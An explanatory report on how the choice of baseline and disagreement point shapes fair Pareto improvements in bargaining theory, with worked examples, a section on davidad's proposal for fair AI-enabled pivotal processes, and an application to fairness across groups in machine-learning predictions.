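# Choosing the baseline for a fair Pareto improvement, and who gains influence from the choice

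## What a fair Pareto improvement is and why it needs a baseline

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off, judged by their own preferences. Economists use the term, which comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, as a minimal test of a policy or deal. The test ignores the size of the gains, so a trade that brings one side a thousand pounds and the other a penny passes. In a *fair* Pareto improvement, the parties must also divide the gains fairly.

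Whether a party gains from a proposed agreement or ends up worse off depends on the outcome we compare it with, which is called the baseline. People rarely ask what the baseline is in everyday trade, because a buyer and a seller who fail to agree keep what they have. Bargains over a shared lake, a peace treaty or the use of a very powerful AI system have no such obvious baseline. Several outcomes could serve as one, and each favours some parties over others, so choosing the baseline settles much of the bargain.

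### Utility and the bargaining problem

The standard way of describing a bargain comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Each party has a utility, a number for every outcome that is higher the more the party likes that outcome. The party's choices between gambles determine the relative distances between these numbers. In Nash's example, Mr Smith may get a Buick, a Cadillac or a coin toss between the two, and the utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of the cars. So if Smith is indifferent between getting the Buick for certain and tossing a coin for a Cadillac or nothing, the Buick's utility is halfway between the utilities of nothing and the Cadillac. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Smith's numbers by ten leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so a utility of 8 for Smith and 4 for somebody else does not mean that Smith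 is twice as satisfied.

Nash's main example is a barter between two people who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash lists what each object is worth to each of them. Before any trade, Bill's things give him a utility of 12 and Jack's give him 6. If Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen, Bill gives up 2 and gets 10, while Jack gives up 1 and gets 4. Their utilities rise from (12, 6) to (20, 9), which is a Pareto improvement. Trading the whip and the bat for the knife then adds 2 to each person's utility, and trading the ball for the toy adds 2 to Bill's and leaves Jack's unchanged. After all three swaps their utilities are (24, 11), and any further exchange that helps one of them hurts the other. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient.

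Three more terms complete the set-up:

- The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach together, including the ones they reach by lottery (they could toss a coin for the hat).
- The disagreement point is the utility each party gets if bargaining fails, here (12, 6).
- A bargaining solution is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and picks one outcome.

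The best-known rule, the Nash solution, maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In the barter, it picks (24, 11), where Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Nash calls this a "fair bargain". The unequal gains don't count against that description, because the two scales have no common unit.

If the pen had been Bill's from the start, the disagreement point would move to (22, 5), but the feasible set would stay the same because the nine objects and the two men's tastes are unchanged. The Nash solution would then let Bill keep the ball as well and give him a one-in-four chance of the whip, for payoffs of (26.5, 9.5). Moving the disagreement point would therefore leave Jack with less and Bill with more.

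In general, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, the approach treats two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point as the same problem, and so gives them the same solution, however different they are physically. Critics have attacked the theory for this. But it also means that once the rule and the feasible set are in place, ownership, past wrongs and military strength can affect the division only through the disagreement point.

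A bargaining solution can be read as a description of what bargainers will do or as a recommendation of the sort an arbitrator would make. If it is a description, the disagreement point is a question of fact. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff. If they fail to agree, the old tariff stays and the country does not join, and either side can bring this about alone by saying no. If the solution is a recommendation, the arbitrator is free to measure gains from an outcome that no party could bring about. No citizen can produce a world without superintelligent AI by refusing a deal, so anyone who proposes that world as a baseline needs some argument for it other than a prediction.

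### One proposal, two baselines

Bill and Jack's baseline was easy to choose because Nash restricted his paper to cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Without that restriction, choosing a baseline is harder.

Suppose two villages fish the same lake, and let each village's utility be its daily catch in tonnes. Today they land 4 tonnes each, written (4, 4). Without a deal, the second village will keep buying bigger boats, the fish stock will shrink, and the catches will gradually change to (2, 5). Somebody proposes quotas that would give (3, 6).

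Each village gains a tonne compared with the forecast, but the first village loses a tonne compared with today. So the proposal is a Pareto improvement if the baseline is the forecast, but not if it is today's catch, and the villages can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it is one. The second village will point out that today's catch is no longer available, which gives the first village a good reason to sign if it has no better option. That doesn't settle whether the deal treats the first village fairly, because the bigger boats made the forecast so bad for it.

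A baseline has two distinct uses. The Pareto baseline is the outcome used to filter proposals, ruling out any that would leave a party worse off than it would be under that outcome. The disagreement point, which some authors call the "negotiation baseline", is used to divide the gains by setting the point from which each party's gain is measured. The same outcome can serve both purposes, or a different outcome can be used for each.

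The difference is clear if the villages could land 10 tonnes a day under good management and split them in any proportion. The quotas above fall one tonne short of this, so they are not Pareto efficient. If a tonne is worth the same at every point along the split, the Nash solution splits the gains equally unless the filter rules out that split.

| Pareto baseline | Disagreement point | First village | Second village |
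|---|---|---|---|
| Today (4, 4) | Today (4, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| Forecast (2, 5) | Forecast (2, 5) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Today (4, 4) | Forecast (2, 5) | 4 | 6 |

With today as the baseline, the villages have 2 tonnes of gains to share and get one each. With the forecast as the baseline, they have 3 tonnes to share, but an equal split leaves the first village below its present catch. In the last row, the gains are still measured from the forecast, but neither village may end up with less than it has today, so the split is (4, 6). The first village then keeps its present catch, and the second gets the whole improvement on today. A deal can therefore be very lopsided even if it leaves nobody worse off than now.

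The Pareto baseline can also have no effect. If the lake could yield 12 tonnes, using the forecast alone would lead to (4.5, 7.5), which already gives both villages more than they catch today, so adding today's catch as the Pareto baseline would change nothing. When the gains are large, arguing over who might fall below the baseline can distract from the disagreement point, which still determines the division.

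Bargaining theorists have built models with two such outcomes. *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome* (Gupta and Livne, 1988) adds to the usual conflict outcome a "reference outcome", which all the bargainers agree the solution must improve on. The reference outcome must be better for the parties than conflict, while still leaving room for improvement. The lake does not fit this model, because today's catch is worse for the second village than the forecast is, so that village has no reason to accept today as the floor. Many of the hard cases also have a disputed floor, which is much harder to work with than an agreed one.

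### The phrase in the discussion of AI

The phrase "fair Pareto improvements" entered the discussion of AI through David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who directs the Safeguarded AI research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. He published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* in August 2023, partly to preserve an earlier tweet, so the phrase may be a little older. Most of the list's thirteen items are technical, and the approach behind them is to contain a superintelligent system and let out only plans that come with a formal proof of safety.

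Item 13 is about whom those plans should serve. It concerns "pivotal processes", the field's term for using powerful AI to end the period of acute danger from AI. Dalrymple writes that there is an ethical obligation to propose processes that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He wants citizens to be better off both by their own judgement and by a depersonalised standard of well-being. He gives moral philosophy as a reason, but puts a question mark after it. He adds that, in practice, engineers, governments and other stakeholders have to feel good about the work and be able to cooperate without hiding their goals.

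He proposes accepting differing models and specifications from all the stakeholders, then searching for a Nash solution relative to "the random dictator policy". Under this policy, a lottery picks one party to decide. With a hundred parties and equal chances, each has a 1 per cent chance of getting its own way and a 99 per cent chance of living with somebody else's choice. Each party's disagreement point is its expected utility from this lottery.

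A commenter under the post objected, thinking that the lottery winner could decide everything. Dalrymple replied that the winner would only choose which Pareto improvement to carry out, and that "no superintelligence" was the baseline for what counts as one. On that reading, the proposal uses two outcomes, as in the last row of the table. The first is the Pareto baseline, which is the world without superintelligence, and the proposal excludes any plan that leaves somebody worse off than they would be in that world. The second is the disagreement point, which is the result of a random dictator choosing among the remaining plans.

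The list is still in use, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) takes its catalogue of "orthodox problems" from it. Dalrymple has since become much more hopeful about AI systems. He explains why in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a 2026 dialogue between Vals and Dalrymple (davidad), but he still describes the good as involving "Pareto-improving flourishing".

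There are other possible baselines besides his two outcomes. A baseline can come from a forecast of what would happen without a deal, as with the lake. If the parties threaten to harm each other should talks fail, that forecast may become a threat point, which is a disagreement point where they carry out their threats. A baseline can also come from rights or fair shares that a party holds no matter how weak it is, or from the outcome the parties already expect and have planned around.

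### What counts as influence

In this report, a party's influence is how far the outcome follows that party's preferences. We need this measure to say which parties a baseline favours.

Raw utility cannot serve as the measure, as one of Kıbrıs's examples shows. In the tariff negotiation, each side's payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the Nash solution sets the tariff at one half and gives each side a payoff of one half. Kıbrıs then doubles all of the European Union's payoffs. The solution now gives the Union 1 and the candidate country one half, but the tariff is still one half, so the Union is no better off.

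When the parties want the same divisible thing, the natural measure is each party's share of it. In the lake example, the first village gets 50 per cent of the catch if today is the baseline for both filtering and dividing, 35 per cent if the forecast is the baseline for both, and 40 per cent if today is used for filtering and the forecast for dividing.

A party's share of the resources is a poor measure of its influence when the parties want different things, and a worse one when some of them care about how the others live. A group might take almost no resources from an agreement and still get a rule that governs everybody's conduct. In such cases, a better measure is the weight on the party's utility in the agreement. If the parties can use lotteries, every Pareto-efficient agreement maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights determine how much of one party's utility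 is worth giving up for a unit of another's. In Nash's original barter example, a unit of Jack's utility weighs as much as 2.4 units of Bill's. If Bill is given the pen before the bargaining starts, their units weigh the same, so Jack's relative weight falls by more than half.

Weights depend on the arbitrary units of utility, and doubling Jack's utility numbers would halve his weight, so the figure of 2.4 does not mean that Jack mattered more than Bill in the first bargain. One can compare the same party's weight under two baselines if the units are held fixed, but even then the weights sometimes miss a change that matters. The villages can trade catch one for one at every split of the 10 tonnes, so their weights are equal in all three rows of the table, and one can see that the first village's position has changed only from the shares.

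## Computing the agreement and measuring each party's influence

How a baseline affects who gets what depends on the rule that turns it into an agreement. The Nash solution has two main alternatives, and a party can do better under one rule than another with the same baseline. Below, uA and uB are the utilities of parties A and B in the agreement, and dA and dB are their utilities at the disagreement point, so A's gain is uA − dA.

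### Three rules for dividing the gains

For two parties, the product that the Nash solution maximises is (uA − dA) × (uB − dB). With more parties, we multiply all of their gains together. Nash argued for the product indirectly. He listed four conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should meet, and proved that only this rule meets them all:

- Pareto optimality: the chosen outcome is Pareto efficient.
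- Symmetry: if nothing in the numbers distinguishes the parties, they get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale leaves the chosen outcome unchanged.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some of the rejected outcomes become unavailable, the chosen outcome stays the same.

The fourth axiom is the controversial one. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 that, under the Nash solution, a party can lose because new outcomes have become available. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) illustrates this with two feasible sets that share a disagreement point. In the smaller set, the Nash solution gives each party 0.7. The larger set contains every outcome in the smaller one, but its Nash solution gives one party 0.8 and the other 0.65.

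Kalai and Smorodinsky kept the first three axioms and replaced the fourth with individual monotonicity. If new outcomes become available while the other party's best possible payoff stays the same, a party must not lose. For two parties, only one rule meets this set of axioms. Let mA be the most A could get without pushing B below dB, and define mB in the same way. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome where

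(uA − dA) / (mA − dA) = (uB − dB) / (mB − dB).

If both fractions equal 0.6, each party has 60 per cent of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

The egalitarian solution, which Kalai analysed in 1977, gives both parties the largest equal gain possible, so uA − dA = uB − dB. It is strongly monotonic, meaning that no party loses when new outcomes become available, even if those outcomes change a party's best payoff. But it guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, so it may choose an outcome where one party could still gain without the other losing.

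The three rules also differ in how they respond to rescaling a utility. Adding a constant to all of B's numbers changes none of the outcomes, because the constant drops out of B's gain. Multiplying B's numbers by ten doesn't change the Nash outcome, because it multiplies every Nash product by ten, or the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, because it multiplies the top and bottom of B's fraction by ten. But it does change the egalitarian outcome, because B now reaches any given gain with a tenth of the improvement. Anyone who uses the egalitarian solution therefore has to say how much of B's satisfaction equals one unit of A's, and that exchange rate can shift the outcome as much as the baseline does.

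*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) cites Alvin Roth's 1979 proof that no rule can meet all four Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms when there are three or more parties. The usual fix weakens the individual monotonicity axiom and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

### Dividing a fixed sum

The simplest bargain is over a fixed sum S, when both parties value every unit of it equally. B gets whatever A does not, so the Nash product is

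(uA − dA) × (S − uA − dB).

Moving one small unit from B to A raises the first factor and lowers the second by the same amount. This increases the product as long as the first factor is the smaller one, so the product is largest when the two are equal. Setting uA − dA = S − uA − dB gives

uA = (S + dA − dB) / 2.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same answer here. Either party could gain at most the whole surplus, S − dA − dB, so giving each party the same fraction of its maximum gain also gives them equal gains. For the lake with 10 tonnes to share and a forecast of (2, 5), the formula gives the first village (10 + 2 − 5) / 2 = 3.5 tonnes, as before.

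If A's disagreement payoff rises by one unit, A ends up with half a unit more and B with half a unit less. A gains the same amount if B's disagreement payoff falls by one unit. A party therefore gains as much from making disagreement worse for its opponent as from making it better for itself, and either change is worthwhile if the party gives up less than half a unit of payoff per unit of change.

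With n parties, each gets its disagreement payoff plus an equal share of the surplus. If one party's disagreement payoff rises by one unit, its final payoff rises by (n − 1)/n and each other party's falls by 1/n. With ten parties, that party gains 0.9 and the other nine lose 0.1 each. So when there are more parties, each has more reason to improve its own disagreement payoff, and each of the others has less reason to stop it.

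### When one party has diminishing returns

Now suppose A and B divide a cake. A's utility is its share x, and B's is the square root of its share, √(1 − x). Both utilities run from 0 to 1, but B gets most of its satisfaction from the first few slices. If both parties get nothing without a deal, the three rules work as follows:

- Nash: x√(1 − x) is largest at x = 2/3.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: each party could gain at most 1, so we need x = √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618.
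- Egalitarian: the equation is the same, because both parties' best possible gains happen to be 1.

If A could get 0.25 without a deal, its share rises under all three rules.

| Rule | A's share from (0, 0) | A's share from (0.25, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.714 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.75 |

The same improvement in A's fallback raises A's share of the cake by 0.083 under Nash, 0.096 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.132 under the egalitarian solution. With linear utilities, the increase would have been 0.125 under all three.

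The Kalai–Smorodinsky figure in the last column depends on how a party's best possible payoff is defined. We take B's to be √0.75 there, because A must keep its 0.25. Han and colleagues don't impose that requirement, so under their definition B's best payoff would be 1 and A's share would fall to 0.677. The egalitarian figures depend on the scale of each party's utility numbers. If we double B's utility numbers, B's share with a baseline of (0, 0) drops from 0.382 to 0.172, while the other two rules give the same division as before.

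Under Nash, B gets only a third of the cake because its returns diminish. The Nash product rises whenever a change adds a larger percentage to one party's gain than it takes off the other's. If the cake is divided equally and one hundredth of it then moves from B to A, A's share and utility both rise by 2 per cent. B's share falls by 2 per cent, but its utility falls by only about 1 per cent, because a square root changes half as fast in percentage terms. The move therefore raises the product, and further moves keep raising it until A has twice as much cake as B. More generally, if B's utility is its share raised to a power r between 0 and 1, B gets r/(1 + r) of the cake, so the faster its returns diminish, the less it gets.

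In bargaining theory, this is the effect of risk aversion, because the utilities come from choices between gambles. With a square-root utility, B is indifferent between a quarter of the cake for certain and a coin toss for the whole cake. Whether B should get less for that reason depends on what the solution is for. If we want to predict what bargainers will do, the result makes sense. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points to models in which parties take turns making offers and each rejection might end the talks. These models lead to the Nash solution, and a party that dislikes gambling will accept less to avoid that risk. An arbitrator may find the result much harder to defend. B's returns may diminish quickly because B is poor and the first slices keep it alive, and most people would not call that a reason to give B less.

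However, in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and Risk Sensitivity*, Lahiri (1988) proposes a rule under which, when there are two parties, a party that becomes more risk averse gains and its opponent loses.

### The weight hidden in the Nash solution

The Nash outcome is Pareto efficient, so it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and we can work out the weights.

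Let u be the Nash outcome and v any other feasible outcome. The parties could use a lottery to move a tiny fraction t of the way from u to v. Party i's gain would then change by t(vi − ui), which as a proportion of its gain is t(vi − ui)/(ui − di). For tiny changes, the percentage change in a product is the sum of the percentage changes in its factors. The product is already as large as it can be, so this sum cannot be positive. Therefore, if each party's weight is

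wi = 1 / (ui − di),

no feasible outcome has a larger weighted sum of utilities than u does.

In the barter between Bill and Jack, the gains of 12 and 5 give weights of 1/12 and 1/5, so Jack's weight is 2.4 times Bill's, the figure given earlier. In the cake example, raising A's fallback from 0 to 0.25 cuts A's gain from 0.667 to 0.5 and B's from 0.577 to 0.5. A's weight therefore rises from 0.87 times B's to equal B's.

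A party's utility gets a high weight when its gain is small, because one per cent of its gain counts for as much as one per cent of anybody else's, however little that is in absolute terms. Suppose one party gains 0.01 and another gains 0.5. The Nash solution then allows a change that lowers the first party's utility only if it raises the second party's by at least 50 times as much. The product of the gains is zero if any gain is zero, so the Nash solution leaves every party with some gain as long as there is an outcome that all of them prefer to the baseline. If one party cannot gain, every product is zero, and we have to leave that party out of the product before we can use the rule to choose an outcome.

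The formula uses only each party's gain, not how much it had to begin with, so it does not favor the worst off as such. If a rich party goes from 90 to 95 and a poor one from 2 to 12, the rich party's utility has twice the weight of the poor party's. A party may gain little because it is already close to its ideal outcome or because what it wants would require the others to give up a lot, and the weight is the same in either case. A party can therefore have a high weight and still get very little from the deal. A better baseline gives a party more weight than it would otherwise have had.

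Choosing the weights without a baseline, for instance by putting everybody's utility on a common scale and adding, can leave some parties worse off than they would be without any compromise. Treutlein makes this argument about cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, though he agrees that they must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an efficient outcome. In the cake example, adding the two utilities with equal weights gives A three quarters of the cake and B a utility of 0.5, whatever the fallbacks are. If B could have had 0.6 without a deal, it has no reason to sign. The Nash weights avoid this problem because they depend on the disagreement point.

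### Moving one party's baseline when there are several parties

With two parties and an efficient outcome, anything that raises A's payoff must lower B's. With more parties, it is less obvious whose payoff falls. In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, Thomson (1987) tested the best-known solutions by raising one party's disagreement payoff and holding everything else fixed. He found that this party's own payoff rises, but that the solutions do not generally meet the stronger requirement that no other party gains.

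A bystander can benefit when another party's fallback improves. Suppose three flatmates share a loudspeaker. A and C want jazz, B wants opera, and each person's utility is the fraction of the time that their music is on. If they can't agree, the speaker stays off and everybody gets 0. With jazz on for a fraction j of the time, the Nash product is j × j × (1 − j), which is largest at j = 2/3. Then A buys headphones that would give A a utility of 0.25 without a deal. The product becomes (j − 0.25) × j × (1 − j), and jazz goes up to 72 per cent of the time. C's utility rises from 0.67 to 0.72, although C's own fallback is still 0, and B's utility falls from 0.33 to 0.28.

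So a party that improves its fallback can count on gaining, but the effect on any particular third party depends on whose interests overlap with whose. If the outcome was already efficient, someone else must lose, though parties that want what the stronger party wants may gain too.

Such windfalls are impossible if each party's payoff must fall whenever anyone else's disagreement payoff rises. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) shows that this requirement, with some others, leaves only the weighted egalitarian solutions, in which the parties' gains stay in fixed proportions. In the flat, equal gains measured from A's new fallback mean jazz for 62.5 per cent of the time, which gives A 0.625 and B 0.375, each a gain of 0.375. C must also end up with 0.375, so C would have to leave the flat for a quarter of the time to avoid hearing too much jazz. C's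 absence helps nobody, but weak Pareto optimality permits this kind of waste.

The direction in which the disagreement point moves also matters. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* derives the Nash solution for any number of parties mainly from the requirement that moving the disagreement point straight towards the agreement does not change the agreement. In the lake example, the villages go from a forecast of (2, 5) to an agreement of (3.5, 6.5). Suppose an interim deal becomes the new disagreement point. A deal that gives each village half of its gain, (2.75, 5.75), does not affect the final split, but a deal of (3.5, 5) raises the first village's final catch from 3.5 to 4.25 tonnes. A party that cannot change the original baseline may therefore still gain a good deal from the terms of an interim arrangement.

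### How the number of parties changes the result

The rules treat all parties alike, so the division depends on who counts as a party. Suppose three villages are dividing 12 tonnes, all three must consent, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. Under the rules, each gets 4 tonnes. If two of them merge into one party, each party gets 6 tonnes, so the merged villages get only 3 tonnes each. John Harsanyi pointed out this result in 1977. It is known as the joint-bargaining paradox because we usually expect people to gain strength by joining forces.

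Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, derive the same paradox from a rule that applies the Nash solution both across groups and within each group. They find that it arises in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. In the example, each village had a veto, so the two villages that merged replaced two vetoes with one. Chae and Heidhues also find that when smaller groups can achieve something without the rest, bargaining as a group can benefit its members.

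In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) traces the loss to the right to make proposals. In his earlier model, every group had the same chance of making the next proposal, so when two of three people merged, their joint chance fell from two thirds to one half. He changed the model so that a group's chance is proportional to its size, and applied the new model to a three-person economy from earlier work by other economists. Persons 1 and 2 can each earn 1 alone, and all three together can earn about 5.19. As a pair, 1 and 2 can earn 2.5 with full information but only 2 with private information, because they can't trust each other enough to earn more. The table shows what each person can expect.

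| | Bargaining separately | As a pair, equal chance per group | As a pair, chance proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| Private information | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

With private information, each of them loses about 0.01 by merging if the pair has a single right to propose, and gains about 0.03 if they keep both rights. These figures come from the Owen value and Vidal-Puga's variant of it, which assign payoffs according to what people contribute to different groups. Neither value is a Nash solution, so the figures support the explanation but don't prove that it also holds for the Nash rule.

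The reverse of merging is replication, which Kalai also studied in 1977. Suppose p identical copies of A and q identical copies of B bargain, and each copy of a party gets the same utility from the outcome. The Nash product is then

(uA − dA)^p × (uB − dB)^q,

so the outcome is the one we would get with only A and B if their gains had unequal exponents. In a division of a fixed sum, A's side would get p/(p + q) of the surplus. The hidden weight on A's utility becomes p/(uA − dA). An arbitrator can also choose the exponents directly, for example by using the populations of two countries.

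The flatmates are a case of replication. A lone jazz lover facing B would get jazz half of the time, and the second jazz lover raises that to two thirds. If A and C sent a single delegate, the share would go back to half. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, jazz would get half of the time with or without C, provided that nobody has headphones, because those rules are based on the smallest gain, which doesn't change when a second person with the same tastes joins. So when people share an outcome, the choice of rule determines whether a larger group gets more influence.

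When the parties divide something up, the number of parties affects the split under all three rules. If the first village at the lake could register as two hamlets with a forecast catch of 1 tonne each, three parties would share the 3 tonnes of gains, and the hamlets would land 4 tonnes between them instead of 3.5. To get the same 4 tonnes by changing its fallback, the village would have to raise its forecast catch by 1 tonne.

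All these calculations leave out what some parties could do without the others. Treutlein shows that members of a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving a Nash agreement and cooperating with each other. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that economists still lack a widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus when smaller coalitions have options of their own. So with many parties, a single disagreement payoff for each may not be enough to determine who has influence.

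### Relative and absolute gains in practice

The choice between equal fractions and equal amounts matters in practice in machine learning, where developers often use one model to make predictions about several groups of people. Han and colleagues treat this as a bargain between the groups. A group's disagreement payoff comes from a simple baseline predictor, such as one that guesses the average for everybody. Its best possible payoff comes from the model with the lowest error for that group. They define relative improvement as the reduction in error a group gets, as a fraction of the reduction it would get from its best model, and choose the model that makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. They call this maximin relative improvement, and for two groups it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

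Suppose one group's ideal model would reduce that group's errors by 100 points, and another group's ideal model would reduce that group's errors by 20. Suppose also that the two groups can trade improvements in proportion, so that each model lies on a straight line between (100, 0) and (0, 20).

| What the rule equalises | First group's improvement | Second group's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of possible improvement (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 50 points (50%) | 10 points (50%) |
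| Points gained over the baseline (egalitarian) | 16.7 points (17%) | 16.7 points (83%) |
| Points short of the group's own best (minimax regret) | 83.3 points (83%) | 3.3 points (17%) |

The Nash solution also gives (50, 10) here. The last rule, minimax regret, is common in machine learning. It minimizes the largest shortfall from any group's ideal outcome and does not use the baseline, so it gives most of the improvement to the group that had the most to gain.

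Han and colleagues tested the methods on the 2018 American Community Survey, predicting the incomes of full-time workers in all 50 US states. They split the workers by sex or race and used age, education, marital status or householder status as the predictor, which made 400 cases. In each case, they fitted 10,001 linear models with different weights on the two groups to trace the efficient compromises. The groups had roughly equal room for improvement, within a ratio of 0.8 to 1.25, in only 27 per cent of the cases. In 26 per cent, one group had more than twice as much room as the other.

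In North Dakota, the most striking case they describe, predicting income from age offered non-white workers about ten times as much possible improvement as white workers. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement and left white workers worse off than the baseline by 74 per cent of theirs. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57 per cent. When the researchers used education as the predictor in the same state, minimax regret gave women 58 per cent and men −28 per cent. In Hawaii, where the age predictor favoured white workers, minimax regret gave them 78 per cent and non-white workers 24 per cent. Using all four predictors together narrowed the gap between groups, but white workers in North Dakota still had only about a third as much possible improvement as non-white workers.

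The equal percentages aren't evidence that the method is fair, because it equalises them by design. More important here, ignoring the baseline can push a group below it. Maximin relative improvement can't do that if the baseline predictor is among the available models. Choosing the baseline would give every group a relative improvement of zero, so the best available minimum is at least zero. The disagreement point then also serves as the Pareto baseline, and the method needs no separate filter.

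The results also depend on the baseline predictor, which in these tests guesses the overall average income for everyone. A small group whose average income is far from the overall average starts with large errors, and part of its possible improvement comes from predicting the group's own average. Measuring each group's improvement from its own average would remove that part, so 57 per cent of the possible improvement would correspond to a different model. Han and colleagues do not claim that their rule is best everywhere, and they recommend deciding first which axioms matter in a given application. A developer who has a common unit and cares most about strong monotonicity would end up with equal absolute gains.

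## Taking the baseline from what would happen without a deal

The rules for dividing gains start from a disagreement point that somebody has already supplied. The usual way to supply one is to ask what would happen if the parties did not agree, but "no deal" can mean several things. When a union and a firm fail to agree, they may keep talking while the workers strike. The talks may also collapse and the plant close, or the workers may give up and take jobs elsewhere. The literature contains six main candidates of this factual kind:

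- The impasse payoff is what a party gets while the talks drag on.
- The breakdown payoff is what it gets if some event ends the talks for good.
- The outside option is the best it can get by choosing to walk away.
- The equilibrium payoff is what it gets if there is no deal and everybody does what is best for themselves, given what the others do.
- The security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do.
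- The threat point is what it gets if all the parties carry out their threats.

### Delay, breakdown and walking away

What pushes the parties to settle determines which of the first three candidates matters. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties are impatient, and in the other, each refusal might end the talks. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, both models lead to the Nash solution, but with a different disagreement point in each. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) works through the details.

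Suppose first that A and B are impatient. They are sharing 10, and each round of delay cuts the value of whatever they get by 10 per cent. B will accept any offer at least as good as waiting a round and making its own. So if A goes first, A can ask for 5.26 and leave B with 4.74, which is 90 per cent of the 5.26 B could ask for in the next round. As the rounds get shorter, going first matters less and the split approaches 5–5. The disagreement point here is the impasse payoff, which is zero for both.

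The more patient party also gains influence, even if the disagreement point stays the same. If A discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and B at 10 per cent, A gets two thirds of the total. This difference in patience works like unequal exponents in the Nash product. If each round instead costs each party a fixed sum rather than a percentage, the party with even a slightly lower cost takes all or nearly all of the surplus.

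Now suppose neither party minds waiting, but after each refusal there is a small chance that an outside event ends the talks. The disagreement point is then what each party would get if the talks ended that way. If that would leave A with 4 and B with nothing, A gets (10 + 4)/2 = 7 in the deal.

When both pressures are present, the disagreement point lies between impasse and breakdown. Let λ be the rate at which such events occur, ρ a party's discount rate and b its breakdown payoff, and let the impasse payoff be zero. The party's disagreement payoff is then

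λb / (λ + ρ).

If λ and ρ are equal, A's breakdown payoff of 4 counts as 2, and A gets 6 from an equally patient B.

An outside option works differently because a party has to choose it. Suppose A can leave at any time and get 4 elsewhere. A gets 5 by staying, so B has no reason to believe that A will leave, and the split remains 5–5. Economists have often used the value of an outside option as the disagreement point, which would give A 7 here. If A could get 6 elsewhere, B would have to offer 6 to keep A from leaving, but no more. The table assumes that the parties are equally patient, the rounds are very short and B has no outside option.

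| A's outside option | A's share if we use it as the disagreement point | A's share if A has to choose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |

An outside option therefore sets a floor under a party's share, and it changes the split only if that floor is higher than what the party would have got anyway. A fallback of 4 gives A 2 extra units if an accident would impose it, but none if A has to choose it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call the older practice naive and report that treating the option as a floor predicted their subjects' deals well in comparison.

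In a wage dispute, the distinction affects which kinds of support help the workers. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues recommend using what each side receives during the strike as the disagreement point. Strike pay from a union fund can therefore raise the settlement, while a job offer elsewhere that pays the same may have no effect.

These results depend on the details of the procedure. The floor result assumes that a party can leave only after turning down an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Avner Shaked studied markets in which people deal quickly by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. A party can then claim that its offer is final, and the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others. The survey also notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options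 using a somewhat different model.

With three parties, the method may not single out any split. In another example by Shaked, three people take turns proposing how to divide a cake. If a one-round delay reduces the cake's value to them by no more than half, every possible division is an equilibrium. The survey also says that its theory has only peripheral relevance to the question of what a just agreement is.

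### When the parties can hurt each other

In the next game, unlike the earlier ones, each party can affect what the other would get without a deal. A deal gives A and B 10 to share in any proportion. Without one, each side either holds or attacks, and the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
| A attacks | 2, −4 | −2, −6 |

Whatever the other side does, an attack by A lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 7, and an attack by B lowers B's payoff by 2 and A's by 4. Because attacking always lowers the attacker's own payoff, in the only equilibrium both hold and each gets 3. With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, the split is 5–5.

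The security levels are much lower. A can guarantee itself −1 by holding, because the worst B can then do is attack. B can guarantee itself −4, also by holding. With (−1, −4) as the baseline, A gets (10 − 1 + 4)/2 = 6.5 and B gets 3.5.

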